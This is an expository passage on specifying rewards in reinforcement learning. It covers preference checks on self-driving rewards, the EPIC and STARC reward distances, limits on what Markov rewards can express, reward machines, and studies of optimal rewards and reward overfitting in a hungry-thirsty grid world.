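The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the car to stay parked.

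Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily a reward can reverse this order. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 1 for each step and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3. A parked car earns 0, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

Seven of the nine published rewards have this fault, though one is for the racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply. Another is the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, which gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 0 for staying parked and 501 for crashing halfway, because the crash itself subtracts only about 2 points.

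The other two rewards put the trips in the right order. One of them comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections. The car loses 0.01 at every time step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues consider a left turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. They leave out discounting, which most of the papers used to help the algorithm learn. The returns are:

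- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1;
- stay parked until time runs out: 100 × (−0.01) = −1;
- complete the turn: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8.

This order is correct, but a car that sets off will sometimes crash and sometimes succeed. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). Driving and staying parked are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. This is the indifference point. Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5 per cent of its attempts, or about one in six.

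To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes about 5.06 turns per crash and drives another half-turn on the trip where it crashes. At 20 metres per turn, that is about one collision every 110 metres.

They compare all nine rewards with estimates of police-reported collisions in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers and still score higher by driving than by staying parked. The comparison is loose, since crossing an intersection is riskier per kilometre than driving on an open road, but that difference probably can't explain a gap of this size.

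We can also work out the collision penalty that would put the intersection reward's indifference point at the drunk teenager's collision rate. The strictest reward has its indifference point at about one collision per kilometre, so the estimate for the drunk teenager must be about one per 2,000 kilometres, or one per 100,000 turns of 20 metres. Completing a turn is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, so the penalty would need to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

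Such a large penalty could stop an agent from learning to drive at all. An untrained agent crashes often, so staying parked would be its best option, and it might never get enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, but they tested neither. Changing the reward gradually does not always work. In the experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, agents got worse as a temporary bonus faded.

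Knox also warns about clipping, in which training software limits rewards to a fixed range. If a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000 and reaching the destination gives 1, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the two equally important.

A designer can choose the penalty by expressing every outcome in money. US government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car on a reward measured in money.

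### What three trips can and cannot reveal

The indifference calculation requires the returns of three trips but no training or transition probabilities. The designer doesn't need to know how often the car skids or how other drivers react, because those facts affect only the car's actual success rate, and the calculation gives the rate it would need.

It does require other facts about the environment, such as the length of the route, the duration of a time step and the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 when other objects blocked the car's view. With that limit, staying parked returns −3. If the other two returns stay the same, the indifference point falls to 7.1/10.9, or about 0.65, so driving is better even if the car crashes on a third of attempts. With a time limit above 202 seconds, staying parked returns less than −10.1, so even a certain crash is better.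 The same reward can therefore pass or fail the preference check depending on the time limit.

Comparing a few trips can prove a reward faulty but not sound, because the fault may lie in a comparison nobody thought to make. Suppose a reward measures progress as the share of the route completed. One taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

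*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, makes a similar objection. It calls the eight checks a manual approach and argues that it is impractical to verify by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. It proposes using programs that generate critical traffic scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks.

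### A distance between two rewards

A designer who has a second reward to compare with the first can use a formula to cover many more transitions than a person can check by hand. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed such a formula, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), to evaluate rewards learned from human data by comparing them with a known true reward.

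Researchers usually evaluated a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching the result. This can make a good reward look bad if the training goes wrong, and it can also hide errors in a bad one. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

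EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward to a standard version, its canonical form. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and next state are random, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping the reward with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s′). It also lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so subtracting m(s) cancels the −Φ(s). Similarly, adding γm(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′), and the last term cancels the constants. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same canonical form.

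EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance ranges from 0, for perfectly correlated rewards, to 1, for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either.

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a workshop, with discount factor γ = 0.5. A "presence" reward gives 1 whenever the robot ends a step in the workshop. A "doorway" reward gives 4 for entering the workshop, −4 for leaving it and 0 for staying in either room.

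| Move | Presence reward | Doorway reward | Presence, canonical | Doorway, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Hall to workshop | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Workshop to hall | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Workshop to workshop | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the doorway reward, the average on leaving the hall is 2, the average on leaving the workshop is −2, and M is 0. The canonical value for moving from the hall to the workshop is therefore 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 = 1. Every canonical value of the doorway reward is twice the corresponding value of the presence reward, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. The original columns have a correlation of 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38.

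The doorway reward is twice the presence reward plus a shaping term whose potential is 4 in the workshop and 0 in the hall, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the robot's dynamics. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, a measure that can assign zero distance to two different rewards is a pseudometric rather than a metric.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, meaning the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for reward R₂ instead of the best policy for R₁, its loss under R₁ is at most

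16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of R₁. K is small when the coverage distribution gives enough weight to the transitions that the two policies make. The bound holds for any dynamics for which such a K exists.

EPIC can therefore reveal differences that don't show up in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff gives up 1 unit of reward on a detour that avoids the risk of a −4 penalty. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, so EPIC detects the difference even if the agent never slips in training.

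They also tested EPIC on learned rewards for a maze. Two had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. Agents trained on them had true returns of about −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents' true returns were about −27 and −31. The small distances also predicted good performance when the researchers moved the maze's wall and trained new agents.

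But the measured distance depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward everywhere except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random exploration, which rarely reached the spot, but 0.397 when they mixed random exploration with an expert's behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

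### A small distance between opposite goals

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue in *STARC* (2023) that EPIC's guarantee bounds the wrong quantity. The bound grows with the overall size of the reward, including any part the agent's choices cannot affect. They want to bound the loss as a share of the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies.

An example with two buttons shows the difference. After the agent presses either button, a lamp turns green or red with equal probability. Both rewards give 10 for green and −10 for red. The "left" reward adds 1 for pressing the left button, and the "right" reward adds 1 for pressing the right one.

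The lamp's contribution averages zero whatever the agent does, so only the extra point affects which policy is best. Always pressing the right button is the best policy under the right reward and the worst under the left reward. But the correlation mostly reflects the lamp. With uniform distributions, each canonical value is 10 or −10 with 0.5 added or subtracted for the button, which gives a correlation of 0.995 and an EPIC distance of 0.05. If the lamp is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.0005, although the two goals are still opposite. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, because ‖R₁‖ grows as fast as the distance shrinks.

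Skalse and colleagues say that a distance is sound if it rules out such cases. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under R₁ and R₂. The distance d is sound if there is a fixed number U such that, whenever a change from policy π to policy π′ does not lower J₂,

J₁(π) − J₁(π′) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

In the button example, switching from left to right raises the return under the right reward but drops it from the maximum to the minimum under the left reward. So a sound measure of distance between the two rewards can't shrink towards zero as the lamp's value grows.

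A distance is complete if there is a fixed positive number L such that, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂, some change of policy lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂) without lowering J₂. A small value of a sound distance guarantees a small relative loss, while a large value of a complete distance means that a large relative loss is possible.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and that it is not complete either. For example, removing the lamp's contribution from the left reward leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, but the EPIC distance between the old and new rewards is about 0.69.

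### How STARC uses the dynamics

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that are both sound and complete. Each is built in three steps.

1. Convert each reward to a canonical form that removes potential-based shaping and also removes any shifting of reward between an action's possible next states that keeps the average the same.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero, so that scaling doesn't matter.
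3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example as the ordinary straight-line distance.

One canonical form starts with any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and uses its value V(s), the expected return from state s under that policy:

C(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) ]

The average E uses the environment's real transition probabilities. In the button example, the lamp's contribution disappears from this average. The canonical values for the left and right buttons are 0.5 and −0.5 under the left reward, and −0.5 and 0.5 under the right reward. These two sets of values are opposites, so after scaling, the straight-line distance between them is 2, the maximum.

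Now suppose someone rewires the lamp to turn green 60 per cent of the time after a left press and 40 per cent after a right press. On average, the lamp now adds 2 to a left press and subtracts 2 from a right press.

| Chance of green after left / right | Left reward, average for left / right | Right reward, average for left / right | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
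| 60% / 40% | 3 / −2 | 2 / −1 | 0.05 | 0 |

With the rewired lamp, pressing left is best under both rewards, and both rank all policies in the same order. The rewiring made opposite goals equivalent without changing either reward.

A distance that ignores the dynamics can't get both cases right, because it leaves out the lamp's probabilities and so gives the same number for both. With the original lamp, a sound distance must be above zero, because optimising one reward loses everything under the other. Once the lamp is rewired, no policy change that is good under one reward is bad under the other, so a complete distance must be zero.

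Gleave and colleagues had already noted a simpler version of this limit. If an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies can have the same return, so an agent that optimises the wrong reward does no worse, however different that reward looks from the right one.

The dynamics also matter when the rewards are learned. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's canonical form uses a learned reward's values outside the data it was trained on, where they may be inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that takes the dynamics into account. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions, and that it isn't complete in some environments.

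They also measured how well each distance correlated with regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. So EPIC was still informative on typical random rewards, even though it can fail badly on rewards like those in the button example.

STARC is harder to measure accurately in larger environments. In a test with a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The real distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was about 0.9, probably because random errors add up instead of cancelling out. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was about 1.7. The four rewards they tested still ranked in the expected order, so the estimates could show which was closer to the true reward.

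Skalse and colleagues don't consider STARC's need for the environment's dynamics a meaningful limitation. STARC requires only samples from the environment, not the transition probabilities, and anyone training an agent there already has those samples. To judge a reward for a different environment, Skalse and colleagues recommend using that environment's dynamics.

This advice is practical, but it makes the distance between two rewards specific to a particular environment. A designer can establish that two rewards are equivalent in every environment if they differ only by scaling and potential-based shaping. The harm that any other difference can do depends on the environment in which the agent will act. A designer who cannot yet sample from that environment can still use EPIC or a version of STARC that doesn't use the environment's dynamics, but both have weaker guarantees.

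## The walk around a grid: a task that no reward can express

Checking or comparing rewards is only useful if some reward matches the designer's goal, and sometimes none does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a DeepMind blog post by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), describes a robot in the corner of a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. The robot should go all the way around the obstacle, clockwise or counterclockwise. If its state is just its position, no Markov reward function makes these two behaviours better than all others.

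A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't include that information.

### Three ways to state a task

The post summarises a paper of the same name, in which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They consider three ways of stating a task:

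- **A set of acceptable policies.** All policies in the set must tie for the highest return from the starting state. In a looser version, their returns may differ, as long as each acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one.
- **An ordering of policies.** The designer might rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and the returns must follow that order.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here of a fixed length. The designer might want the agent to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach a subgoal in under twenty.

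Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environments have a task that no Markov reward can capture. But not every environment has such a task. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest captures any set of acceptable policies.

A single deterministic policy is also easy to express. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. This works under any transition dynamics, because the policy earns the highest possible reward at every step. A designer could therefore reward only clockwise steps, and the best policy would be acceptable. But this reward ranks the counterclockwise walk, which is just as good, below pacing back and forth. Because training often stops short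 of the best policy, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires a reward to rank all policies correctly.

### The proof in two rooms

Suppose an agent moves between a left room and a right room. It has two actions, a and b, and either one takes it to the other room. The designer wants it to use a different action in each room. If we write the action for the left room first, the policies "a, b" and "b, a" are acceptable, while "a, a" and "b, b" are not.

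1. If "a, b" is optimal from every state, then a is an optimal action in the left room and b is an optimal action in the right room.
2. If "b, a" is also optimal from every state, then b is optimal in the left room and a is optimal in the right room.
3. Both actions are therefore optimal in both rooms. A policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so "a, a" and "b, b" are optimal too.

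The argument works because, with a Markov reward, the value of an action depends only on what happens from the current state onwards, not on what the agent did in the other room.

Abel and colleagues require acceptable policies to be optimal only from the starting state. That makes no difference here, because the agent visits both rooms, and a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. Likewise, both walks on the grid visit every cell around the obstacle. If both walks are optimal, then both directions are optimal in every cell, and so pacing back and forth is optimal too.

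The two-room task also fails the looser test. Let L(a) and L(b) be the rewards in the left room, and R(a) and R(b) those in the right room. Starting on the left, the policy "a, b" has the return

V(a, b) = (L(a) + γR(b))/(1 − γ²)

The other three returns have the same form, so

V(a, b) + V(b, a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b)

The two acceptable policies have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues note that this kind of task still can't be expressed even if the designer can choose the discount factor or the transition dynamics.

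Some tasks pass the looser test but fail the strict one. An example is the task in which every policy except "b, b" is acceptable. With a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies return 10, 5.3 and 4.7, while "b, b" returns 0, so the task passes the looser test. It fails the strict test because, by the equation, if the three acceptable policies tie, "b, b" must tie with them.

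### Adding the direction of travel

The designer of the grid task can add the direction of the robot's last move to its state, so that one state is being in the top-left corner and moving clockwise. The designer can then express the task with a reward of 1 for the first step in either direction, 1 for each later step that keeps the same direction, and 0 for each reversal. With γ = 0.9, a robot that never reverses has a return of 10 in either direction. If it reverses only on its second step, its return is 9.1.

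The grid and the effects of the robot's moves are unchanged. The designer has changed only the description of the robot's situation, which is part of the environment. Under the old description, no reward values would have worked. A follow-up paper, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), showed that constructing a suitable state also resolves the two-room task.

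Practical tasks often need this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, this reward isn't Markov.

Adding the whole history to the state always provides enough memory, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Often a small summary is enough. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) considers an agent that serves several objectives with different discount factors. If one objective has a discount factor of 0.5 and another 0.9, the second's weight relative to the first grows over time. The right reward for a step therefore depends on when it happens, but the state needs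 only one extra number per objective.

### Reward machines

A designer can also write the memory into the reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a reward machine as a small program with a finite number of internal states. At each step, a labelling function detects relevant events in the environment, such as the agent picking up coffee. These events and the machine's current state determine its next state and, in the simple version, the reward.

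In one of their examples, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to a second state when the agent gets the coffee. Reaching the office from the second state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

A machine for the grid needs three states:

| Machine state | Robot's step | Reward | Next machine state |
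|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Clockwise | 1 | Clockwise |
| Not started | Counterclockwise | 1 | Counterclockwise |
| Clockwise | Clockwise | 1 | Clockwise |
| Clockwise | Counterclockwise | 0 | Counterclockwise |
| Counterclockwise | Counterclockwise | 1 | Counterclockwise |
| Counterclockwise | Clockwise | 0 | Clockwise |

This machine ranks the two full walks above every other fixed choice of direction for each cell, even if the robot sees only its position. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise proves that reward machines can produce a ranking of the two-room kind, which Markov rewards cannot produce.

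Learning from the machine's rewards is harder if the agent can't observe the machine's state. A Q-learning agent that keeps one value for each position and action mixes experiences from clockwise and counterclockwise walks, although the same step earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore let the agent choose actions based on both the environment's state and the machine's state. The reward is Markov in this combined state, so standard algorithms work.

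Because the agent can inspect the reward machine, it can work out what reward a step would have earned in each machine state and learn from all of these rewards at once. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that using the machine's structure in ways like this made learning more efficient. But a reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a room.

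### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or proves that there is none. It uses linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often the agent takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
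2. List the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and calculate the same frequencies.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Look for rewards that meet these constraints with ε above zero. If there are none, no Markov reward captures the task.

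The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. These changes must take an unacceptable policy through the fringe before it becomes acceptable. The original policy's return is therefore no higher than that of a fringe policy, and every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable ones.

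In the two-room task, the fringe consists of "a, a" and "b, b". Adding their two constraints gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm correctly reports that no reward can express the task.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, as long as rewards can take any value. If the designer can use only a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

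Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets without one rose as the acceptable policies became more different. So these failures also occur outside specially constructed examples, although the exact shares probably depend on the environments.

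The algorithm requires the transition dynamics, and its answer may not hold in other environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose a reward that is sure to work.

### Which goals a reward can express

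These results bear on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

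- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
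- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The two-room task breaks the last axiom. In the right room, *b* is better than *a* if the agent took *a* in the left room, and worse if it took *b*. A discount can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. The first four axioms alone guarantee a reward, though it may depend on the whole history.

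Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward with a fixed set of states can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. In the two rooms, we could count uses of a and b separately and judge each policy by the smaller discounted count. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies both score 4.7 and the others score 0. This measure captures the task exactly, which no weighted sum of the two counts can do.

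They prove a similar result for aversion to risk. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. A defender of the reward hypothesis can again extend the state, this time to record the total so far. The designer can then reward each increase in the square root of the total, so the guaranteed option earns 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

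Extending the state doesn't help with goals that break the other axioms. Suppose a designer wants to maximize income while keeping average energy use within a limit. Option A earns 5 and uses exactly the limit, B earns 10 but exceeds the limit by 1, and C earns 0 and stays 1 below it. A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But an even mix of B and C meets the limit and earns 5 on average, while an even mix of A and C earns only 2.5. Mixing both options with C has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

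A designer who gives safety absolute priority over speed violates continuity, because no gain in speed can make up for even a tiny extra risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that preferences satisfying the other four axioms can be expressed as a list of rewards in order of priority, where a later reward only breaks ties in the earlier ones. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but warns that using a reward rules out goals with values that can't be compared, because such goals violate completeness.

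Bowling and colleagues reply to some critics that people's irrational behaviour doesn't show that their goals are irrational. This is fair when the behaviour is a mistake, but a designer can deliberately choose a limit on average energy use or a strict priority for safety. The theorem shows what the designer must give up to express such a goal as a single reward.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues for eliminating the reward function. Its main example is the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, for which it says there is no known way to break the problem of maximising a sparse reward into manageable parts. This objection is about using rewards to find good policies, so it would apply even if a reward expressed the goal perfectly.

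Bowling and colleagues' preferences don't refer to any particular environment. If they satisfy the axioms, the same reward and discounts rank policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions. Abel and colleagues' tasks may specify policies, and these tasks can lack such a reward because the same policy can produce different histories when the environment changes. Some goals also depend directly on what the environment allows, such as Skalse and Abate's example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting state. Two agents can have identical histories even if only one of them could have gone back, so a preference between histories can't capture this goal.

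## The hungry and thirsty agent: 5,196 rewards tried in one grid world

A reward that expresses the designer's goal perfectly can still be a poor one to train on. Singh, Lewis and Barto showed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid divided by walls with gaps.

One corner of the grid has food and another has water. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step, but it only works at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent therefore has to keep travelling between the two corners. The true task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking matters only because it allows the agent to eat.

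Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 rewards, each of which assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. We can write such a reward as four numbers in a fixed order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The metric is then [0, 0, 1, 1]. For each reward, they trained Q-learning agents over a single life of 75,000 steps and counted the steps on which the agents were fed.

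Rewards that gave a positive number for being fed and zero otherwise, as the metric does, performed very poorly. Adding a penalty for hunger helped, presumably because it makes the near-zero initial Q-values too high, which encourages exploration. But the best reward, [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], also makes a hungry agent lose 0.04 more per step when it is thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had this kind of extra penalty, and only a narrow range of sizes worked. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

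### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned this into a general problem. The designer fixes a learner A, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments and a metric F. Learner A starts from scratch in a randomly chosen environment and trains on reward r, which produces a history h. The optimal reward is

r* = the candidate r with the highest average F(h)

The history includes the time the agent spends learning, so a reward that quickly leads to good behaviour can beat one whose best policy is better but takes longer to find.

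The best reward depends on the environments as well as the learner. Water helps the agent in every version of the grid, so a reward that penalizes thirst is useful. The water's position differs between versions, so each agent has to learn it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied how the best reward depends on the learner's limits. Their agent hunts for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors and is scored by the number it eats. It learns a model of the grid and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The candidate rewards combine a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the agent hasn't recently taken in its current location and situation.

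With no planning, the agent acts randomly and the reward makes no difference. If it plans eight or more steps ahead, it can always foresee reaching the worm, and rewarding only eating is optimal. Between these extremes the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without any limits never needs a reward that differs from the designer's metric.

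In a second experiment, the agent could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about 9 worms per million steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 6,000. With the best mixed reward, which weighted the bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating, it ate about 74,500. An agent that could remember where it had already looked ate about 115,000.

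A reward fitted to a learner's weakness may still work in a different environment. Sorg and colleagues gave another agent a reward that included a penalty for entering places where its predictions were often wrong. They tuned this reward in a grid with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, and then used it in a grid with a strong fan that the agent's model couldn't represent. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step there, compared with 0.081 with a reward tuned in that grid and 0.034 when only eating was rewarded. They call the test small and preliminary.

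### Changing the learner and keeping the rewards

Booth and colleagues returned to the hungry and thirsty agent to test how much the ranking of rewards depends on the learner. They divided its life into 200-step episodes and let each of the four reward numbers take one of nine values from −1 to 1, which gives 6,561 combinations. They excluded rewards that obviously make it best to stay at the water and drink, which left 5,196. Their stated exclusion rule would leave only 3,996, so the filter they ran was probably looser.

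The researchers trained Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, ten times per setting, and ranked the rewards by the total number of fed steps during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Training neural networks takes longer, so they used only 107 rewards to compare Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

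They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.07 means the two rankings agree on the order of only about 53 or 54 per cent of pairs.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
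| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Each of the other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Knowing which rewards work well for one learner is therefore little help in predicting which work well for another. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each score averages only ten runs. For example, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

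Booth and colleagues call the problem reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment without a reward. A reward r₁ is overfit to some contexts if there is another reward r₂ such that

- r₁ gives a higher average score on the true metric than r₂ in those contexts;
- r₁ gives a lower average score than r₂ over the whole range of contexts.

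This definition is broad. A reward counts as overfit if it is the best one for a particular learner but not the best one overall, however small the difference.

### The same optimum, learned well or badly

Booth and colleagues retested the most striking rewards with 1,000 runs each, which removes most of the noise. The table shows some of their results, converted to the average number of fed steps per 200-step episode over all of training. A dash means they did not retest that combination.

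| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 6 | 47 | – |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 50 | 41 | 5 |

The first reward is the metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step, which is harmless because every episode has the same length.

The second reward also has the same best policies as the metric. It rewards the agent only for being fed and not thirsty, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and it can't influence whether thirst returns just as it eats. Apart from a constant, the reward is therefore proportional to the number of successful meals. Yet with γ = 0.99, the agent is fed for about an eighth as many steps as with the first reward.

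Booth and colleagues don't explain this case, but the size of the hunger penalty may be responsible. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step makes staying hungry forever worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the Q-values start near zero, they must fall a long way before the agent can tell good actions from bad ones. Staying hungry is worth only −5 under the same reward with γ = 0.8 or under the first reward with γ = 0.99, and agents learned well in both cases.

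The third reward fails because discounting can change which policy is best, whereas the second only makes the best policy hard to learn. The third reward penalises a hungry agent slightly more when the agent isn't thirsty, so drinking lowers the agent's reward at first and helps only once it reaches the food. With γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for only 3 per cent of its value, so drinking may no longer be worthwhile.

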